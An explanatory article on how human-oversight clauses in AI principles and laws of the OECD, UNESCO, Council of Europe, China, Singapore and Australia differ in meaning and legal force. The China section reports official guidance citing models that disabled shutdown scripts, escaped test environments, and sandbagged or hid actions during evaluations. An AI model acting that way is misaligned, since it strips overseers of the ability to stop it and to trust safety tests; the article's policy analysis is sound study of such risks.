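# Human oversight requirements in national AI principles and their legal force

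## What human oversight clauses say and what gives a rule legal force

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Governments began to write it into national AI principles in the late 2010s, and it has become one of the more common promises in the field. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 sets of principles from governments, companies and other organisations and found some form of human control in 69% of them.

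Human oversight clauses use similar wording but differ widely in what they require. Some require a person to approve every decision, while others require only that someone be able to switch the system off. They also differ in legal force, meaning who must obey, who can enforce the rule and what happens on breach. A company that ignores a sentence about human oversight may face a fine if it appears in a statute, but no penalty if the same sentence appears in a strategy paper.

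### One welfare office, three kinds of control

A welfare office might pay housing benefit to 50,000 households but have enough investigators to examine only about a thousand closely. It could buy software that scores every claimant's risk of fraud or error, and use the scores to decide whom to investigate. For the claimant, an investigation means letters, demands for bank statements, perhaps a home visit and sometimes a suspended payment.

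With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The software can put a claimant at the top of the list, but no investigation opens until a caseworker approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. High scores open investigations automatically, and a supervisor can cancel one or halt the whole batch. *Human control* means, more broadly, that people decide whether and how a system runs and can end its operation. The director chose the software, set the threshold for a high score, and can drop the software and go back to random checks. The office can have this kind of control even if nobody looks at individual scores.

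Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. In the loop, the process produces no decision without the person, while on the loop it finishes unless the person intervenes. Baum and Laux argue that these roles differ in kind, although an older scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" at adjacent levels, as if the second were just slightly more automatic. When staff in the welfare office fall behind, an approval rule leaves investigations unopened, whereas a veto rule lets unjustified ones go ahead.

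Being in the loop is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, though. Baum and Laux's definition includes compulsory sign-off, however routine it has become, so a caseworker who clicks "approve" four hundred times in a morning is in the loop. Lawyers who want more ask for *meaningful human involvement*, which means review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. Even such a reviewer may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish a person's position in the process from the legal duty of oversight, which also requires the person to be ready and able to intervene effectively.

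Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which decision is counted. The office might require a caseworker to sign every decision to cut a benefit, but let the software alone choose whom to investigate. It could then truthfully report a human in the loop. Yet a claimant might spend two months gathering bank statements and be cleared by the investigators, without any human having reviewed the choice to investigate them.

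Timing also matters for oversight on the loop. Baum and Laux count as overseers on the loop a supervisor who watches a live dashboard, an auditor who reads the logs once a month, and a manager who sets the limits in advance and revises them later. Only the supervisor can stop a particular letter from reaching a claimant, though the auditor and the manager can improve the process for later claimants.

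### Where the national clauses come from

Much of the vocabulary in national principles matches two international texts. The earlier is the 2019 *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from it a month after its adoption. By July 2021, 46 governments had adopted the Recommendation, according to *AI Watch*, a tracker from the law firm White & Case.

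The OECD Recommendation covers human oversight in its principle on human rights and democratic values. "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in building, deploying or operating a system, should put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", in a manner that fits the context and the state of the art. The 2019 wording was "capacity for human determination". When ministers revised the Recommendation in May 2024, they also added that people should, "as appropriate", have the means to override a system, repair it or take it out of service safely if it risks causing undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour.

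This requires little of the welfare office. The words "such as" make oversight one example of a safeguard, and "capacity" requires only that somebody could step in, even if nobody ever does. An office that sends its letters automatically and has a working off switch could reasonably claim to comply.

UNESCO (2021), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was more specific in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It stated that "final human determination should apply" where a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death. This is close to requiring a human in the loop. Elsewhere the text is looser. People may choose to rely on AI because it does a job well, but they decide whether to "cede control in limited contexts", and life and death decisions should as a rule stay with people. Member states should also ensure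 that responsibility can always be traced to a physical person or an existing legal entity. UNESCO counts both public scrutiny and review by individuals as human oversight.

Whether the stricter sentence applies to the welfare office depends on how hard its decision is to reverse. Opening an investigation is fairly easy to reverse, so the sentence probably does not cover it. Stopping a family's housing benefit is harder to reverse if the family then loses its home, so the sentence may cover that. UNESCO's members left each state to decide which decisions count as hard to reverse, and recommended that states apply the whole text "on a voluntary basis".

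### Four questions to ask of any clause

How much force a clause has depends on whom it binds, what it requires them to do, who can enforce it, and what happens if they breach it.

The OECD Recommendation is addressed to governments and to AI actors generally, and it asks them to have the capacity to oversee AI. No court or regulator can enforce it, and ignoring it leads at most to embarrassment when the OECD's digital policy committee next reports on countries' progress. The OECD chose this form over a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation carries a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow it.

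The same questions, put to five kinds of rule, give roughly the following picture. The entries describe the usual case, and individual countries differ.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | What they must do | Who can enforce it | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published principle | Nobody, in law | Aim for oversight where appropriate | No one directly | Criticism |
| Internal government directive | Departments and their staff | Follow set steps, such as human approval of certain decisions | The ministry in charge of the directive | Internal measures, such as a halted project |
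| Statute | Whomever the legislature names, often including companies | Meet the duty as the legislature defined it | Regulators and courts, sometimes at the request of the person affected | Fines, damages, or loss of the decision's legal effect |
| Treaty | States that have ratified it | Pass or keep national measures | Other states and treaty bodies, occasionally an international court | Often only diplomatic pressure |
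| Constitutional ruling | The legislature and the authorities under it | Stay within the limits the court has set | The constitutional court, and other courts that follow it | The law or practice falls |

An internal government directive, such as Canada's on automated decisions, can be far more detailed than any principle and still not bind private companies. A statute can bind them. The EU AI Act, for instance, backs its duty of effective oversight with fines. A constitutional ruling binds lawmakers too. If a court holds that a welfare office's scoring violates a basic right, the office cannot rely on the statute that authorised it. But courts decide only the cases that people bring, so a ruling may settle whether one system is lawful and leave the status of similar systems unclear.

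### A treaty that does not yet bind

A treaty's place on this scale depends heavily on its details, even though treaties might be expected to rank near the top. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an example. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, describes the Convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

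The Convention places its duties on states. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf, which would include our welfare office and a contractor running the score for it. For other private companies, a state can either apply the Convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Those measures may be voluntary, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the drafters' commentary on the text. Norway has chosen to apply the principles to private companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

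Article 8 obliges each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk. It does not use the word "human", but the Explanatory Report encourages states to provide for reliable oversight, including human oversight. The report's commentary on Article 15, which covers systems that significantly affect human rights, goes further and gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of an effective safeguard. Where appropriate, the reviewers should have the competence, training and authority for the role, and the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. This is much nearer to meaningful involvement than anything in the OECD text, but the Explanatory Report is an aid to interpreting the treaty and is not itself binding. Early drafts of the Convention gave affected people a right to human review, but the negotiators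 had removed it by July 2023.

Enforcement is mostly domestic. Each party must give people a way to complain and set up an independent body with adequate powers to oversee compliance. Parties must also report to one another within two years and periodically after that. States settle disputes with one another by negotiation or other peaceful means. The Convention creates no court and sets no penalties, so a claimant challenging the welfare office would depend on the remedies in national law.

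As of late October 2026, the Convention was not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027. Until then, signing obliges a state to do little more than avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

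### How soft law gains force

*Soft law* is the usual name for principles, guidance and codes that no court or regulator can enforce directly. They can still have legal effect indirectly, in several ways.

The surest way for non-binding wording to gain legal force is adoption, in which a legislature copies it into a statute or states copy it into a treaty. The wording then has the force of the new instrument. For example, Article 2 of the Council of Europe treaty repeats the OECD's November 2023 definition of an AI system almost word for word ("can influence" became "may influence"). The EU AI Act's definition also builds on the OECD's, as White & Case note, though the two are not identical. Wording from a non-binding document therefore now helps determine which systems fall under the Act, which carries heavy fines. However, Article 8 of the treaty does not include the OECD's phrase about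 human agency and oversight.

Procurement is quicker because it does not require the legislature to act. The welfare office's contract can require the supplier to provide a way to pause the system and a log of every override. If the supplier leaves these out, the office can withhold payment or sue. The claimant usually cannot sue to enforce the contract, because it is between the office and the supplier.

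A person harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence but has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Published principles can serve as evidence of what careful operators do. If many guidelines recommend a human check before a system takes drastic action, a company that had no such check will have to explain why. The judge may still decide that the guidelines were only aspirations, or that the check would have made no difference to the harm.

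Administrative law also binds public bodies. In English law and many systems descended from it, an authority that publishes a policy must normally follow it or have a good reason for departing from it. An official who has legal discretion must also actually exercise it. A caseworker who treats an AI system's score as final may therefore be acting unlawfully even in a country with no AI rules, and a court can set the decision aside and order the office to decide again.

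Consumer protection law can hold companies to their own promises. A lender that advertises human review of every refusal but doesn't provide it risks legal action for deception. In the United States this requires no new AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and two other agencies said in a 2023 joint statement that their existing powers cover AI. But the promise must be specific enough to be false, and a statement such as "We believe in human-centred AI" probably isn't.

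Finally, judges can use soft law to interpret binding law. When a statute calls for "appropriate safeguards", a court must decide what is appropriate, and wording that dozens of governments have endorsed is an obvious source of guidance. The court also decides how much weight to give that wording, so a company reading the OECD principles today can't be sure whether a judge will treat them as a standard or as background.

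### What "self-learning" runs together

AI systems are said to "learn" in three quite different situations, and oversight is much harder in one of them. People often doubt that any of these rules can work for systems that learn.

Suppose the developer trains the welfare scoring model on ten years of past cases and then stops updating it. This is a *frozen model*. A claimant who applies in December gets the same score as one with the same details who applied in January. The scores may become less accurate as rents rise or benefit rules change, but an auditor who examined the model in January would find the same model in December.

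Perhaps more commonly, the developer retrains the model on newer cases and issues a new version every few months. Each version stays fixed until the next one. The decision rules change only on known dates, so the office can compare the new version with the old one before switching and can go back if the results are worse. For anyone who wants a human to approve changes, each release is the natural time to require it.

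A *self-learning system* in the strict sense changes its own decision rules from data after the office has put it into use. The result of every closed investigation feeds back into the score overnight. Because there is no release date, there is no obvious moment for anyone to approve the change. Such a system can also reinforce its own errors. Investigators find fraud where the score sends them, the score rises for similar people, and the office sends more investigators to check them. A supervisor looking at the dashboard would see a rising success rate. To detect the problem, the office would need to check a random sample of claimants with low scores, and somebody would have to decide to fund that.

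The international texts only briefly address systems that keep changing after deployment. In 2023 the OECD added to its definition that systems differ in their "adaptiveness after deployment", to reflect that some keep evolving. The Convention calls for testing, where appropriate, before first use and again when a system is "significantly modified". That works well for a model updated in releases but rather badly for a score that shifts slightly every night, because each night's change may be insignificant even if the changes over a year are significant.

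The Council of Europe commentary lists opacity separately from adaptability. It also acknowledges that even the people who designed a system often cannot trace the precise path to a result. A frozen neural network with millions of parameters can be opaque without ever changing, while a table of eight weighted factors is easy to read even if it updates itself every night.

These two problems need different remedies. An office worried about change can limit what the system may alter, record each state and keep the means to restore an earlier one. These measures don't help a caseworker understand why a frozen network flagged a particular claimant. The caseworker needs evidence from outside the score, beginning with the claimant's file, and enough time to read it. The large language models behind most chatbots generally raise the problem of opacity more than that of change. Developers mostly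 release them as frozen versions, and even the developers can't fully trace how a model produced a given answer.

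## China's norm that AI stay under human control, and the rules built on it

China's 2021 AI principles require human control in much stronger terms than the OECD's "capacity for human agency and oversight". Article 3(IV) of the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) requires everyone involved with AI to ensure that humans have "fully autonomous decision-making rights". Humans must also have the right to accept or reject AI services, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI or terminate an AI system's operation at any time. The clause has no qualifier such as "where appropriate", and it ends by requiring that AI be "always under human control".

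The committee that issued the Norms is a state body for AI governance. Chinese authorities have since issued more detailed rules on some of the same ideas, including an ethics review with penalties and instructions to courts on liability.

### What the rights would demand

Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to settle car claims. If everyone took the Norms literally, the four rights would demand roughly this:

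| Right | Developer of the assistant | Insurer | Customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To make one's own decisions | Build it to propose a settlement and show its evidence | Give claims staff the time and authority to depart from the proposal | Decide personally whether to take the offer |
| To accept or reject the service | Make sure claims can proceed without the assistant | Keep staff who can handle a claim from start to finish | Find out that the assistant is AI, and ask for a person |
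| To withdraw at any time | Provide an exit at every step and save the claim so far | Pick up the claim where the customer left it, without penalty | Use the exit |
| To terminate the system at any time | Build a stop function that the system cannot block | Decide who may use it, and keep a manual process in reserve | Probably nothing beyond ending the conversation |

Honouring the right to reject the service would be expensive, since the insurer would need enough trained staff to cope if half its customers rejected the assistant. Article 3(II) is more modest and calls for "appropriate alternatives as necessary" in a passage about vulnerable groups.

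The right to terminate raises a different problem, because the Norms give it to "humans" without specifying which ones. In practice it has to belong to the insurer, the developer or a public authority, since the insurer could hardly use the assistant if any customer could switch it off for everyone. The same clause therefore covers both an individual's freedom to refuse to deal with an AI system, which a customer can sensibly exercise, and an institution's power to shut one down. It gives no guidance for cases where the institution wants to keep running a system that individuals want shut down.

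Article 2 also extends the Norms to anyone who buys, consumes or operates AI products. Under Article 3, they should all learn about AI ethics. Article 3(V) states that humans are the "ultimately responsible entities", so an insurer could not blame its AI assistant for a wrongly refused claim.

The Norms are not enforceable on their own. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated them, notes that they specify no means of enforcement and mention no punishment.

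### An ethics committee for AI projects

Enforceable duties came through research ethics rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), issued by ten Chinese bodies, sets general rules for ethics review in science, covering experiments on people and animals as well as AI. Ten departments adopted a version specific to AI on 20 March 2026 and published it on 3 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026).

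Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates the trial Measures in full in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). The Measures apply to AI research, development and "other activities" in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order, or life and health. They appear to require an ethics committee only at organisations whose research touches ethically sensitive fields, because Article 9 refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 rules, which sets that condition for organisations working on AI. Geopolitechs reads the requirement more broadly, as covering every university, research institute and company that develops AI. An organisation without a committee can entrust the review to an outside service centre, which works under official supervision.

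If a company wants to develop software for driverless delivery vans, for example, the head of the project applies to the company's committee with a plan that covers the algorithms, data and testing methods. The application must also assess the ethical risks and explain how the company would handle an emergency. The committee then chooses a review procedure based on the risk. Under the general procedure, at least five members meet, and the committee as a whole must include experts in fields such as AI technology, ethics and law. They have 30 days, or longer in complex cases, to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. The applicant has three working days to object.

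Controllability is one of six matters the committee must focus on. For the vans, Article 15 would require it to check whether the software can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference, such as snow or a jammed sensor. The committee must also check whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of the system, and whether the company has plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies. A separate item on accountability covers logs.

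This is considerably weaker than the 2021 wording, because the right to terminate a system "at any time" has become an ability to intervene. A human on the loop, such as someone who watches the vans remotely and can take over, would probably satisfy the article. It also sets no threshold, such as how many seconds a remote operator may take to stop a van, so one company's committee could pass a design that another would refuse.

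Some projects need a second review by outside experts. The official list has three entries:

- human–machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve safety or health risks.

The van software would very likely fall under the last entry, but the insurer's assistant probably would not, however independently it worked, because a wrongly refused claim costs money rather than endangering anyone. Once the company's committee gives preliminary approval, the company applies for expert review to the provincial authorities, or to a ministry if the central government controls the company. An expert group checks whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and is reasonable, and replies within 30 days. The committee then makes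 the final decision based on the experts' opinion.

China already requires registration, filing or approval for some generative AI, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes. Article 26 lets developers skip the expert stage if one of these procedures already checks ethics, so a widely used chatbot may never come before the experts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), its official explanation of the Measures, presents this exemption as relief from compliance costs.

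The Measures set no fines. Article 32 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other rules, so the authorities can penalize a company for skipping the review only if they find a penalty there. That is probably easier when a company has leaked personal data than when it has built a van that nobody can stop remotely.

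The Measures are worded as mandatory and backed by penalties under other laws, although the state news agency called them a "trial guideline" in English in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Implementation is at an early stage. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in May, starting in provinces that already host national AI pilot zones.

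### When the system changes after approval

A committee approves a project based on plans and early tests, but the system may behave differently a year later. The Measures address this by requiring the project head to report changes in ethical risk promptly and the committee to carry out follow-up reviews, generally at least every 12 months, or every six months for projects on the expert list. The committee can suspend or end a project. If the risks of a listed project change significantly, the company must go through both reviews again.

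The duty to report depends on a change in risk rather than in the software. This has the advantage of covering a frozen model that becomes dangerous when its surroundings change, for instance when the vans move from an industrial park to a street with a school. But someone has to notice that the risk has changed. If the van software retrained itself every night on the day's driving, it would go through about 180 versions between two half-yearly reviews, and the project head would have to judge which of them, if any, had altered the risk. Two committee members can do a simplified review of minor modifications that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit.

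Geopolitechs likens the arrangement to the "dynamic regulation" of pharmaceuticals. The comparison is a little generous, because outside agencies supervise medicines, while the developer's own committee, which the developer staffs and funds, normally follows up on the van software. Article 9 requires the company to ensure that the committee can work independently, but the Measures set no limit on what a self-learning system may change without new approval.

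The rules may also not cover companies that only use AI. The expert list covers the "development" of systems, so an insurer that buys a finished assistant and adjusts it over the years could argue that the ethics review was its supplier's responsibility.

### Final decisions and AI agents

Change after approval is a bigger problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files by themselves and may do so in ways that neither their developer nor their user expected. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), this was the first time China had systematically treated agents as a distinct subject of regulation.

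According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Opinions state that users should keep final decision-making authority over an agent's autonomous decisions. "Final" can mean two things here. An agent might ask before it buys a train ticket, which puts the user in the loop. Or it might buy the ticket and let the user cancel, which puts the user on the loop and works only if the ticket is refundable. If the agent is sending an email, the user can have the final decision only before it is sent.

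The Straits Times also reports that the Opinions require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The bilingual text edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, has softer wording. It lists these abilities among technologies to develop, along with tools for spotting anomalies, and sets no standard that a particular developer must meet.

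An official explained the reasons in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), saying that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions bring risks such as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour. The official also cited a government target for more than 70% of potential users to adopt agents and similar applications by 2027. The same authorities are therefore trying both to spread agents quickly and to keep them under control.

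The Opinions are a policy document that implements the State Council's "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy. They are not based on an AI statute. Some of their content could later become binding, because they support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, as China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) notes.

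### When stopping the system is not in human hands

The 2021 right to terminate a system at any time depends on the system stopping when told to, and official Chinese guidance no longer takes this for granted. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, drew up the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. A box in the Framework cites industry reports that some models, after a user ordered them to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their tasks. It adds that some models have broken out of test environments into real external systems.

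Concern about losing control of AI has grown with each edition. The Straits Times traces it to the 2024 version, which did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to that scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. Version 3.0 states in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself. Its principle 1.5 repeats the 2021 demand that AI always remain under human control and adds a call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

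Chinese President Xi Jinping used the same phrase in July 2026, and it has since entered China's diplomacy with the United States. Its opposite, "loss of control", has no settled meaning. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature and distinguished two senses. In the first, a system fails to behave according to its rules or its users' wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to manage it. If an agent deletes the wrong folder but its user can still switch it off, it is out of control only in the first sense. An oversight rule that doesn't distinguish the two could treat a working off switch as enough to address both.

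The box also matters for the ethics review, because it describes models that recognised a test and then deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done. A committee that relies on the developer's tests could approve such a model in good faith, and the same behaviour could mislead it again at a follow-up review six months later. TC260 itself says this behaviour casts doubt on the effectiveness of safety evaluation, among other things.

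The Framework is strongly worded but not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it serves instead as a benchmark, which regulators may follow when they supervise products. Companies that ignore it may therefore still be judged against it during an inspection. The Framework also applies only within China, although an escaped agent can attack computers in any country. Partly for such reasons, the columnist Thorbecke argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that China and the United States should slow their race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

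### Whether losing control counts as fault

People already harmed by an AI system need a way to seek redress in court. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued a 24-article Opinion on disputes involving AI, which appears with an official commentary in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). According to the commentary, China still has no dedicated AI law, so the Opinion guides judges in applying existing statutes.

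Article 3 makes fault under Article 1165 of the Civil Code a condition of liability, unless a statute expressly imposes liability without fault or presumes fault. Chinese law holds producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, for instance, and the Opinion deals separately with AI products and with accidents involving self-driving cars.

To judge fault, courts should weigh the setting, how autonomous and transparent the system was, and how far its risks extended. They should also consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the damage. A failure of human control can therefore count as fault, but does not automatically do so.

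Suppose a marketing firm lets an agent publish posts by itself, and one of them falsely accuses a rival restaurant of serving spoiled meat. If the firm had switched off a setting that required approval, that counts against the firm, because it could have controlled the harm and chose not to. If the developer had never offered an approval step, although it could easily have built one, that counts against the developer. If nobody could have foreseen what the agent did or prevented it with existing technology, the restaurant may get no compensation.

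The factor about control could also penalize close supervision. A firm that supervises its agent closely has more power to prevent harm, and so arguably more responsibility for it, than a firm that lets its agent act freely and barely understands it. A court could avoid this result by treating the decision to give up control as the fault. Article 3 allows this reasoning but does not require it.

The duty to step in is clearer once someone complains. Under Article 7, if generated content harms a person's reputation or privacy, the provider becomes liable if it has received proper notice, including preliminary evidence, and fails to take necessary measures, such as stopping the output. The court's newspaper reports that judges may hold the provider liable even without notice where an infringement is obvious. "Companies cannot just profit without taking responsibility," members of the court's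 judicial committee said, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). The Opinion also tells courts how to use injunctions against violations of personality rights, such as the use of a person's face or voice. Of the measures in these documents, an injunction comes closest to giving the affected person an enforceable right to make a system stop, but it covers a particular use and leaves the system running.

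People's Court Daily describes the Opinion as a normative document, which ranks below a formal judicial interpretation, a document Chinese courts can cite as law. The Opinion still has considerable practical weight because China's highest court issued it and any damages award is based on the Civil Code.

### Whom human control protects

Officials present human control as serving the public. The industry ministry's explanation of the ethics Measures cites algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as reasons for acting, and the Supreme People's Court lists people's right to know and to choose in automated decisions among the interests that judges should protect. There is some support for this view in a Geopolitechs report that audits of ride-hailing and food delivery platforms now require a human override in the algorithms to protect workers from exploitation.

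CSET reads the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* more sceptically. In introducing its translation of a draft, CSET describes the review as a check that technology does not endanger lives "or undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The final list of projects that need expert review supports both accounts, because it includes systems that could injure people and systems that could sway public opinion. A tool for organising petitions might therefore face closer scrutiny than loan-approval software, even if the loan software affected far more people's lives.

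The procedures favour institutions over individuals. An applicant can appeal if a committee refuses a project, but people affected by an approved system can only report violations through channels that authorities and companies must set up, or sue after suffering harm. The operator keeps day-to-day control, since the "users" who must be able to intervene may well be the company's staff. The state can demand a second review, change the list of projects that need one, and punish violations.

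Yet the state also lacks a full view of what happens inside the companies. According to The Straits Times, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI developers, a measure the American company Anthropic advocates. China's standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and envisage researchers testing and auditing open models. Between reviews, the authorities depend largely on a company's own committee to notice and report what happens inside it.

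## Voluntary principles in Singapore, Australia and Japan

Singapore has no general AI statute, and companies face no penalty for ignoring its main AI guidance. But the guidance gives managers a method for deciding whether a person should check an AI system's output, which makes it more useful for this decision than China's demand that AI stay under human control. Australia and Japan have also relied mainly on voluntary principles. Australia proposed a compulsory oversight rule in 2024 and dropped it the following year. Japan passed an AI statute in 2025 that left oversight voluntary.

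### Matching human involvement to harm

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), first published its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* in 2019. The second edition (2020) describes three degrees of human involvement: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, where the system acts and nobody can override it.

A company chooses its level of human oversight by estimating how likely a decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. Rating each as high or low gives a matrix of four cells. PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically, based on customers' browsing and purchases. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy. PDPC therefore concludes that the shop needs no human intervention, even if its software often makes bad recommendations.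 The shop should review that choice regularly.

PDPC fills in only the low-severity half of the matrix. It notes that a hospital would view a wrong diagnosis differently from how a clothing shop would view a wrong recommendation, but leaves the hospital to decide how much human oversight to require.

Suppose an emergency department uses a triage tool that ranks arriving patients by urgency, and it ranks one patient in 200 dangerously low. The severity is clearly high, because someone having a heart attack could be left in the waiting room. The probability looks low for each patient, but in a department that sees 300 patients a day, the tool would make about three such errors every two days. The matrix doesn't specify whether to measure probability per patient or per day.

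PDPC's secondary factors include whether people can reverse the harm and whether human involvement is feasible. A patient cannot regain a lost hour of treatment, and a nurse already sees everyone who arrives, so confirming each ranking would take little extra effort. Both factors favour a human in the loop. PDPC's example of a doctor who consults AI about an unfamiliar condition but makes the final diagnosis also supports this. PDPC adds that the system must give the doctor enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weights. A triage nurse who sees only "priority 4" on a screen would have little basis for disagreeing.

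Human review of each decision can also be impractical. Grab, a ride-hailing company based in Singapore, told PDPC that it makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If each took ten seconds to review, Grab would need over 800 people reviewing at any moment. Grab also judged that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life, so it left humans out of the loop but continued to review the model's performance.

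That is reasonable for a passenger who waits three minutes longer. But in its published reasoning, Grab doesn't mention the earnings of a driver who keeps getting worse trips from the system. The company using the matrix also decides what counts as harm, and it may overlook people who are neither its customers nor its managers.

Adopting the framework doesn't excuse a company from any existing law. But PDPC suggests that adopting it can help a company show it handles personal data accountably, which gives the guidance some indirect legal value.

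### When an AI agent should stop and ask

The matrix suits a system that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. An AI agent, however, might read a supplier's invoice, correct a database entry and send a payment within one task, and these steps carry quite different risks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) therefore wrote separate guidance for agents. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* dates this guidance to 22 January 2026 and describes it as the first of its kind in the world.

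The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), accepts that people can't continuously watch everything agents do at scale. It recommends human approval at selected points instead:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment;
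- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the task;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

The agent handling invoices could therefore read them freely but would have to ask for approval before paying them. IMDA wants these requests to be short and to make the risk clear, without pages of logs. A reviewer can accept or reject a simple action, but may do better to edit a complicated plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written reason for accepting or rejecting.

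Too many approval requests will tire reviewers. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, described to IMDA how it handles this in CodeBuddy, a coding agent its engineers use. CodeBuddy reads files without requesting permission. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent within a project. If a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy requests permission again. Permanent permission reduces fatigue, but the engineer no longer reviews each later use of that command, so the safeguard depends on software detecting that something has changed.

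IMDA also suggests that companies check their reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and very fast responses may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Companies can also use data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

These figures are warning signs, but they aren't enough to judge a reviewer. A reviewer who rejects two proposals in a thousand is doing excellent work if the agent makes two mistakes in a thousand, and terrible work if it makes fifty. To tell the difference, a company would need some cases where it already knows the right answer, such as a few deliberately faulty requests added to the queue.

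IMDA says that reviewers should be trained in how agents typically fail and need expertise in the subject they are reviewing. It also warns them that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. Companies can set an agent to do nothing by default if the approval process breaks down, for example because no supervisor is reachable. Most oversight clauses do not specify what happens when the human is absent.

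### Australia's guardrails, proposed and dropped

Australia's government published eight AI Ethics Principles in November 2019. Under the accountability principle, the people responsible for an AI system should be identifiable, and human oversight "should be enabled". Under another, there should be a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects someone. Both are voluntary, and neither specifies who should oversee a system or what they need to know.

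In September 2024 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* proposed ten mandatory guardrails for developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings, and for general-purpose models. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would have counted as high-risk. The fifth guardrail reads: "Enable human control or intervention in an AI system to achieve meaningful human oversight."

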